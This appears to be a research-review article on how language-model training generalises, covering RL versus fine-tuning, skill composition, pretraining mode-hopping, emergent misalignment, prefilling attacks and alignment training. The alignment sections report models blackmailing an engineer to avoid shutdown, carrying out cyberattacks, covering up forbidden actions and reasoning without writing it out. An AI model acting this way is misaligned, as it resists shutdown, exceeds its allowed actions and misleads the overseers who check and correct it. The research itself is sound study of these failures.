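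To explain why the two methods differed, Huan and colleagues measured how far training had moved the models' internal representations. On mathematics questions, the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already writes, while the fine-tuned copy had to imitate another model. But on conversation and instruction-following tasks, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. The team also found that output probabilities changed much less with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, including on those tasks.

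### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning works on answers that a model already writes, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a high k measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

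Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 60% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model would solve 96% of the problems on average, and the trained model only half.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

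A base model could have reached some right answers by luck, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At least one solution was valid for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found, on only two problems, that the base model usually assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, known as *distillation*, raised the whole pass@k curve. This complicates the idea that models memorise when fine-tuned and generalise when trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can teach a model methods it would never have tried, but it can also damage other abilities.

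Yue and colleagues' results apply to the public training methods of early 2025. The researchers suggested that longer training or better exploration might achieve more, and some later researchers say they can. For example, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

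The dispute arises partly because studies test different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so the researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. It consisted of 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then gave each model 200,000 practice problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

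On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, consistently raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems helped less. In this experiment, reinforcement learning gave the models new abilities, but only ones just beyond what they could already do.

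Zhang and colleagues also varied the setting of the stories, for example using teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. Practice in a new setting failed when simple examples from that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, practice worked even on problems with 20 operations. Few specialised kinds of work make up as much as 1% of web text. A larger model might need a smaller share, but the experiment didn't test this.

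Whether training has added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable also depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a base model produces a solution once in ten thousand attempts, an engineer who can run it only once will almost never see it. If training makes that solution appear half the time, the engineer would reasonably call it a new ability, even though the base model could already produce it occasionally.

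### Practice in combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. Its models practised chains of three to five small algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though the models could already solve the separate problems.

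Models also seem to need practice problems that combine skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gave further practice to a model fine-tuned on chains of three operations, then tested it on unfamiliar chains of four. Practice on single operations raised accuracy by 10.0 points to 14.8%, while the same number of practice steps on chains of three raised it by 37.8 points to 42.6%. Practice on chains also improved performance on single operations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, despite often scoring over 69% on each skill. Their scores stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

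Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a more encouraging result from Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. But they learned some structures later than others. They were better at splitting a problem into two balanced halves than at working through a long one-sided chain, and some of these chains remained difficult.

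*Composition-RL* (2026) tried to teach larger models to combine skills by training them on existing problems joined in pairs, then tested them on problems joined in threes.

| Model size | Ordinary practice | Practice with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

With training on joined problems, the smallest model outscored the largest model without it by almost 11 points. Scores on standard tests also rose, so the benefit wasn't limited to joined problems. Models seem able to learn to combine steps through training and then extend this to longer chains. The experiments give much less reason to think that this ability appears without such training when a model can already solve the parts separately.

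### Subjects without practice problems

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a way to mark answers, and many subjects don't have one. Andrew Ho and Adam Hunt, critics whose views The Decoder reported in July 2026, think this is why progress is uneven. Ho says most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into an exercise a program can grade. A researcher can record an expert doing a job well, but the recording doesn't show whether another approach would have worked. GRPO needs that information because the model will try approaches the expert did not. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting targeted data.

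Hunt blames the specialisation he sees in newer models on reinforcement learning, which works well for code because rewards are clear and training data is plentiful. He thinks early language models seemed general because their training text covered many subjects. He is only about 40% confident in his view and accepts that new techniques, such as combining specialised models, could prove him wrong.

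Epoch AI's measurements partly fit this account. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Progress accelerated in this way on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

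The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it also tests programming and can be marked automatically. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. If so, practice may not transfer fully even between two kinds of programming. But the evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

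Huan and colleagues' experiment counts against a stronger version of Hunt's argument, in which training on one subject makes a model worse at everything else. They trained their model only on mathematics, and it improved at least slightly on every other test in the table. The experiment can't show whether such gains continue over much longer training. It is also hard to find out whether progress has slowed in subjects where a program can't mark the answers, because that makes those subjects expensive to test.

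### Practice as both data and scale

Practice problems count as data, since someone has to supply them and a way to check the answers, but the computation used on them counts as scale. The model writes the text it learns from, so a developer can get more training text from the same problems by having it make more attempts. At 8 attempts each, 200,000 problems produce 1.6 million answers, and at 32 they produce 6.4 million. This quadruples the number of training tokens without adding any new tasks. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher when k was large.

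Changing the kind of training can also improve a model without using more computation. Zhang and colleagues compared using a fixed amount of computation entirely for reinforcement learning with first using some of it for ordinary next-token training on problems near the limit of the model's ability. The second approach did 10.8% better on the hardest problems.

The value of a practice problem also depends on the base model. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of including a right answer. If a better base model solves it 5% of the time, the chance is 34%. Pretraining at a larger scale can therefore make a useless practice problem useful. So a gain that first appears during practice may depend on the problems, the computation spent on them and the earlier pretraining. This fits the view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining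 creates latent abilities and later training draws them out.

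## When several rules fit the same training data

A model can answer every training example correctly and still do something unexpected with a new input, because more than one rule can produce the same correct answers. This is called *underdetermination*. For example, a prompt might contain three solved problems (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3) followed by 68 − 60. Doing the arithmetic and continuing the sequence of answers both fit the solved problems, but the first rule gives 8 for the new one and the second gives 4.

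More examples rule out some rules but never all of them. Even if a rule can use only a problem's position in the list, infinitely many rules fit. The formula

answer to problem n = n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 1, 2 and 3 for the first three problems whatever c is. For the fourth it gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number.

Training a model raises the same problem, because two models that give the same probabilities to the training text have the same training loss, however much they differ on other text. Which one training produces depends on the model's design, its starting parameters, the order of the data and any earlier training. Researchers call the resulting preference for some rules over others *inductive bias*. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, one such preference shifted from memorised tasks to a general method as the training tasks became more diverse.

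### Rules that change during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tracked which rules models follow at different points in pretraining. They used checkpoints from two fully open model families, Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion and 70 billion). Five of their six tests have a tempting shallow answer as well as the intended one, while the persona test has only an intended answer.

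| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answers are all 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| What sounds true | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
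| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | 90 to 102 ordinary facts about a historical figure such as Hitler, then "What's your doctor's name?" | None defined | The name of Hitler's doctor |

Only the tests with repeated answers, successive answers and obvious truths are underdetermined in the strict sense, because both rules fit the examples in the prompt. In the flipped-label test, the shallow rule fits the pretraining text but contradicts the prompt, and the bat-and-ball question comes with no examples.

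In the full version of the 1, 2, 3 test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums, so continuing the sequence gives 33. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each gap between these measurements is about 0.4% of the model's training on general text. Wen and colleagues call these sudden switches *mode-hopping* and found them in all six tests. Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including word problems and general knowledge, stayed steady throughout pretraining.

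The switches can affect some kinds of question and not others. In the persona test, from 2 trillion tokens onwards, the same model identified the person described as Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions requiring a further step, such as naming Hitler's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

The same mistake is easy to make on all 494 questions, so a single change in the model's preference can affect nearly all of them at once. The fall from 81% to 0% is therefore closer to one surprising event than to hundreds of separate failures.

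### What might cause the switches

Wen and colleagues checked several simpler explanations. The checkpoints scored steadily on ordinary datasets, which suggests that they were not generally unreliable. All-or-nothing marking, which explains some apparent jumps in emergent abilities, didn't cause the swings. They remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Outside the persona test, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so models could not fail by writing an answer in the wrong format.

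The training mix did not change between checkpoints, because the team used only the general-text stage, in which the documents were randomly shuffled. The models were not undertrained either, since they were trained on between 9 and 90 times as many tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for their size.

The last possibility was ordinary training noise, in which each step overshoots a little. Wen and colleagues trained checkpoints for one more step, and the answers hardly changed even at a high learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. However, the one-step test does not rule out a slower drift over the many steps it takes to train on 20 billion tokens.

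They propose that a model contains several *circuits*, groups of parameters that together carry out a computation, and that these circuits compete for limited capacity. Shallow circuits form early, and more general ones form later without fully replacing them. The most recent training text may determine which kind prevails.

An experiment supports the claim about recent text. The researchers identified which stretches of Olmo 3's training data had pushed it towards subtraction on the 1, 2, 3 test and which towards continuing the sequence. They then trained a checkpoint further on one kind or the other. Each kind kept the model's behaviour steady in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text produced the usual swings. The trial was small and used only one test. It doesn't show that circuits were competing for capacity, because the team inferred the circuits from the models' answers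 and did not observe them inside the models.

### What larger models change

Larger models followed the intended rule more often. On a letter-counting test with repeated answers, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored near 0% throughout pretraining, and it mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question. The 32-billion-parameter version often got these right, but not reliably. In one sense the smaller model was easier to predict, because it was consistently wrong.

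This advantage may come from computation rather than size itself. After training on the same number of tokens, the larger Olmo 3 has used more than four times as much computation as the smaller one. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation, the larger ones showed no advantage.

Larger models were also more consistent across datasets, although the correlations were usually low. A checkpoint that learned flipped labels on one set of film reviews might not do so on another. The correlation between SST-2 and IMDB, two standard sets of reviews, was 0.43. The researchers suspect that IMDB's longer reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which make a model more likely to use the memorised labels. The correlation was near zero between film reviews and news-like topic labels, but strong between paraphrases of the same reviews. A checkpoint therefore doesn't have one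 general tendency to follow shallow or deep rules.

### How much the toy tests matter

The tests are small and artificial. The persona test has only five questions per historical figure, and people rarely ask for a subtraction after 32 answers in numerical order. The models had not been post-trained, and post-training might make them follow the intended rule more dependably. By calling one answer "intelligence" and the other "parrot", Wen and colleagues also assume which rule a model ought to follow. That seems fair for the subtraction, but it is less obvious that a model should accept a prompt's claim that good reviews are negative.

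Some evidence suggests that the tests are relevant to more realistic tasks. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same post-training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of *prefilling attacks*, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue, and the later one resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint beat the final one too, although the final one had trained on more data. But the two chosen checkpoints were extreme cases, and the comparison needs repeating on other models.

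If these switches matter, developers will want to predict them. A common idea is that simpler solutions generalise better, so Wen and colleagues tested several measures of the complexity of a model's internal activity. Average correlations with performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. These correlations are unimpressive because the researchers picked the model's best layer for each measure, and random numbers treated the same way reached about 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well had complex internal activity, while others had simple activity. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that no single simple theory is likely to describe how generalisation develops in pretraining.

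### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also leave it unclear which rule a model will learn, sometimes with worse consequences. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

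This may be because the training examples fit two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user". When the user wants insecure code for a lesson, writing it helps them, so the examples fit only the first rule.

The measured misalignment rate depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

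Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them after training on insecure code. A separate model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the copy trained on insecure code scored in two training runs.

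| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

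Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. If larger models are better at connecting insecure code with a general willingness to do harm, then emergent misalignment is an unwelcome form of cross-task generalisation that strengthens with scale.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The two DeepSeek models are equally large, but only the one with post-training was affected in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, even after accounting for size, though this may only mean that those models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. They suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, but Betley and colleagues found one of their strongest effects in a model with 32 billion. The training data matters too. Other researchers found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training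 it on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training it on bad medical advice.

The misalignment also appeared late in learning, when the affected models had, on average, learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% by step 8 of 40, and its other behaviour got worse only after that. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the problem, but someone who monitored only the coding task would not see the misalignment begin.

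Later research suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Giordani and colleagues that misaligned internal activity lies along almost the same direction as activity already present in the base model (cosine similarity 0.90, where 1 means identical). Other researchers produced broad misalignment by adding a single vector to a model's internal activity. If a general tendency to behave badly is already easy to switch on, a small set of bad examples may be enough.

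Whether fine-tuning makes a model more misaligned can depend on when pretraining stopped. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly less, and the direction changed repeatedly from one checkpoint to the next. Two runs from one starting checkpoint, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, can't measure this variation.

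### Broad rules and narrow ones

Narrow training on data other than insecure code can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on a tiny dataset of archaic bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. They warn that removing suspicious examples from the data may not prevent such effects. Each bird name is harmless, and the rule linking them to a historical period appears nowhere in the text.

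The effects of training sometimes spread in a more orderly way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's answers less as the questions moved further from politics. The training still affected the model's results on a separate test of gender bias.

A model can also learn a rule that is narrower than intended. If every fine-tuning example begins with the same instruction, the model might learn a new behaviour only for prompts that begin that way, rather than in general. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that such patterns have distorted experiments on emergent misalignment. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, and is meant to stop that behaviour from spreading. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced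 emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3% in one model, but that the right prompt could bring much of it back. The model may have learned to misbehave only when something in the prompt resembled the instruction.

### Training that fits two behaviours

Some researchers create this ambiguity on purpose. They train a model on prompts where two behaviours look identical, then test it on prompts where the behaviours differ. For example, if every training prompt asks for an answer in English, a model could learn to use the requested language or to always use English.

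In experiments with Qwen models, a model that had previously followed language instructions was trained only on requests for English, and afterwards it often answered in English even when the prompt asked for Spanish. When the training prompts asked for English, French or German at random, the model still followed requests for Spanish, as one would expect if varied examples rule out the simpler habit of always answering in English. But when the model was trained only on requests for Spanish, it still followed requests for English.

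Other results were even harder to anticipate. Training a model to mention plants when asked also made it mention them when the prompt asked for animals, but the same procedure with elephants and cats had no such effect. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to pick up the new behaviour, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They doubt that any short theory could predict all these outcomes.

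*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes a mechanism for some failures of this kind. It treats a model as a mixture of *policies*, or ways of behaving, each of which may act differently in different situations. Reinforcement learning may change which policy the model uses without changing the policies themselves. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Policy | Success in training | Success after release |
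|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 20% |

A model that mostly uses policy A would succeed about 80% of the time both in training and after release. Reinforcement learning rewards only success in training, so it favours policy B. The training score rises by up to ten points while success after release falls towards 20%. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to approximate a mixture of policies, then confirmed that reinforcement learning selected whichever policy earned the most reward in training. Because they deliberately built in the policies, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

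### Alignment training

The same uncertainty affects *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so they depend on it learning the right rule from a limited set of examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent can achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before further training.

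| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons given | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the first row showed the model declining to do something wrong in a situation much like the test, yet the examples barely helped. They fit many rules, including "avoid this particular kind of trap", while an explanation of why the action would be wrong fits fewer.

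Training on the advice data gave the same result as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a 28th of the text. The advice conversations look quite different from the test because the user has the dilemma and the model takes no action. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit of behaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had not helped. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test can hide a problem without solving it.

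The results depended on the quality of the advice. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the team left this step out, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

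These are encouraging examples of training that carries over to unfamiliar situations, but Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the methods work. They mainly tested two of Anthropic's smaller model classes, and they can't rule out bad behaviour in situations their audits don't cover.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic overall assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training data worked badly. They found better data by testing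 many versions, which suggests that developers can improve generalisation without being able to predict it.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal which rule it has learned, either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activity.

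### A predictable average and an unexpected rule

A model can switch rules with almost no change in its pretraining loss, so a developer could forecast the loss very well without noticing the switch. Suppose one token in 100,000 answers a prompt like the 1, 2, 3 test, and the model's probability for the right answer falls from 80% to 1%. The average loss rises by ln(80)/100,000, or about 0.00004. If the loss were 2, even an excellent forecast, accurate to 0.5%, could be off by about 0.01, more than 200 times as much.

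Broad averages are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that tend to reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated the rate of misbehaviour. But models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use.

Developers may even be able to forecast how often models will follow the intended rule. Wen and colleagues found that models do so more often with more parameters and more training tokens, although nobody has fitted a scaling law to this trend. Even if such a law predicted that a future model would do the subtraction at nine checkpoints out of ten, the developer would still have to test the checkpoint it planned to release.

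## Dividing the credit between scale and data

Suppose a developer replaces a small model trained on old data with a large model trained on new data, and the score on some test rises from 40 to 75. There may be no single answer to how much of the 35-point gain came from the larger model and how much from the data, even if the developer can measure everything perfectly.

### Why the order matters

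Working out the shares requires scores for the two combinations the developer skipped. Here are invented scores for all four:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 52 |
| Large model | 55 | 75 |

Enlarging the model adds 15 points, and then switching to the new data adds another 20. In the reverse order, the new data adds 12 points and the larger model adds 23. Scale therefore accounts for 43% or 66% of the 35-point gain, depending on which change comes first.

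The two answers differ because of an *interaction*: the effect of one change depends on the other. If the separate effects simply added up, the large model with new data would score 40 + 15 + 12, or 67. It actually scores 75. The extra 8 points appear only when the developer makes both changes, so there is no reason to credit them to one change more than the other. This could happen if the new data contained examples of a rare skill that only the larger model had the capacity to learn.

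One compromise is to average over the possible orders, which gives 19 points to scale and 16 to data. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of people earn together. With two changes, it splits the interaction equally. But this is only a convention, and it can mislead someone making a decision. A developer who has the small model and can change only the data will gain 12 points, not 16.

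*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of interaction between scale and data, in which a trillion training tokens are all the word "the". Scaling up on that text would achieve nothing, while the same scaling on ordinary text would achieve a lot. Interactions can also be negative, as with the narrow selections of benchmark-like text that suited small training runs better than large ones.

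The shares of credit also depend on whether the measure is loss or perplexity. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens each lower the loss by about 0.2, in either order, because no term in the formula combines the two. Starting from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, perplexity falls from 12.6 to 10.3 after the first change and to 8.4 after the second, so whichever change comes first gets more of the credit.

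### Patterns among 92 public models

Developers rarely publish all four combinations, so Liu and colleagues looked for patterns among finished models instead. They collected 92 public base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one, they recorded the size, the number of training tokens, design details and whatever the developers had disclosed about the training text.

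Many developers disclose little about their training data, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted these by type. Base models tend to write text that resembles their training data, so these samples hint at what that data contained. For models whose training data the researchers could check, the share of web-like text in the samples correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in training.

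They then used a method based on decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from size and token count alone and then with the other features added. The extra features reduced the average error on every test. The reduction ranged from 3% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, to 28% on Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. The table shows the average error in percentage points on some of the tests.

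| Test | Always predicting the median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

On GSM8K, size and token count remove 9.6 points of error and the other features remove 0.9, but these figures don't cleanly separate the effect of scale from that of data. Liu and colleagues always add size and token count first, so scale gets all the credit for any reduction in error that the other features could also explain. Developers who train on more tokens may also choose their text more carefully, in which case the token count partly reflects data quality. The other features include design as well as data. The researchers also kept whichever features reduced the error most, so the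 0.9-point reduction might be smaller on new models.

To see which features mattered, they used a method based on Shapley values to calculate how far each one moved the predictions. Apart from scale, the share of code in the training data was one of the most important features. Models with more than 20% to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tests such as Lambada and HellaSwag, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models whose unprompted writing looked more like web text did worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Most design choices unrelated to size had little effect.

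These are associations, and they don't show that changing the code share would change the scores. A company building a programming assistant might add code and remove fiction at the same time. Lambada's passages come from novels, so a low score could be due to the missing fiction rather than the added code. Common choices of data and model design also change together over time, and developers may be less likely to release models that turn out badly. Shapley's rule can't correct for any of this, because it divides credit among the features used by the prediction method, which has only learned which features tend to occur with high scores.

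Liu and colleagues say that their analysis of 92 models is observational, and they ran some experiments to check it. They trained models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the mix of text. Models did best on language tests alone with about 8% code, and 15% to 25% gave the best balance between language and code, much as the analysis had predicted. More web text generally made TruthfulQA results worse, though by one measure a model with 50% web text did slightly better than one with 30%. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the observational analysis, but only for very small models early in training.

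### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the best evidence that the effects of data can be mistaken for those of scale or better design. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of a test to prepare a model for that kind of question, without using the test's own questions. A developer might add instructions to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard these practices as legitimate, but they make models hard to compare.

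They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared models trained before November 2023 with newer ones, using

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

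That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

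The researchers also created the same advantage artificially by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data. These models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies that had not been fine-tuned. Training both groups further on the task data removed the difference.

On MMLU, much of the newer models' advantage seems to come from skill with multiple-choice questions. In the usual test, the model picks one of four listed answers. In the alternative *cloze* format, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage on MMLU in this format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are normally presented in the cloze format, and newer models had no clear advantage on them that way, but they led by 11 to 12 points on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

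The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because two hundred million tokens of mathematics problems probably teach a model some mathematics as well as a format. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics, and the older ones may have caught up by training on it. Either way, the difference at equal computation seems to come mainly from data. So much training could also have hidden other differences between the models, since they could reach the same score for different reasons.

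Task data also changes when an ability seems to emerge. For the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much computation it takes for MMLU scores to start rising above chance, and how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation.

| Fine-tuning examples | Computation where scores start to rise | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
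| None | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the rise starts at about one twenty-third of the computation, roughly the difference between a model with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 410 million. The metric doesn't explain the earlier start, because the researchers used accuracy throughout, and the sudden rise remained when they switched to the Brier score. So a developer who compared a small and a large model without first training them on such examples could mistake a lack of task data for a lack of scale.

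The same table is also good evidence for scale. Once all the models have had the same practice, pretraining computation explains nearly all the differences in their scores. But computation depends on both parameters and tokens, so the result can't show which matters more.

### Contamination is a different fault

A model that has trained on the test task has practised on other questions of the same kind, which can improve its answers to new questions. A contaminated model has trained on the test questions themselves. Any answers it memorised help only with those questions, so its score may overstate even how well it generalises within the task.

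Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think contamination is probably not the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. If those models had memorised the answers, they would probably do better in the cloze format too. This argument is based on an average over many models, so any particular model could still be contaminated.

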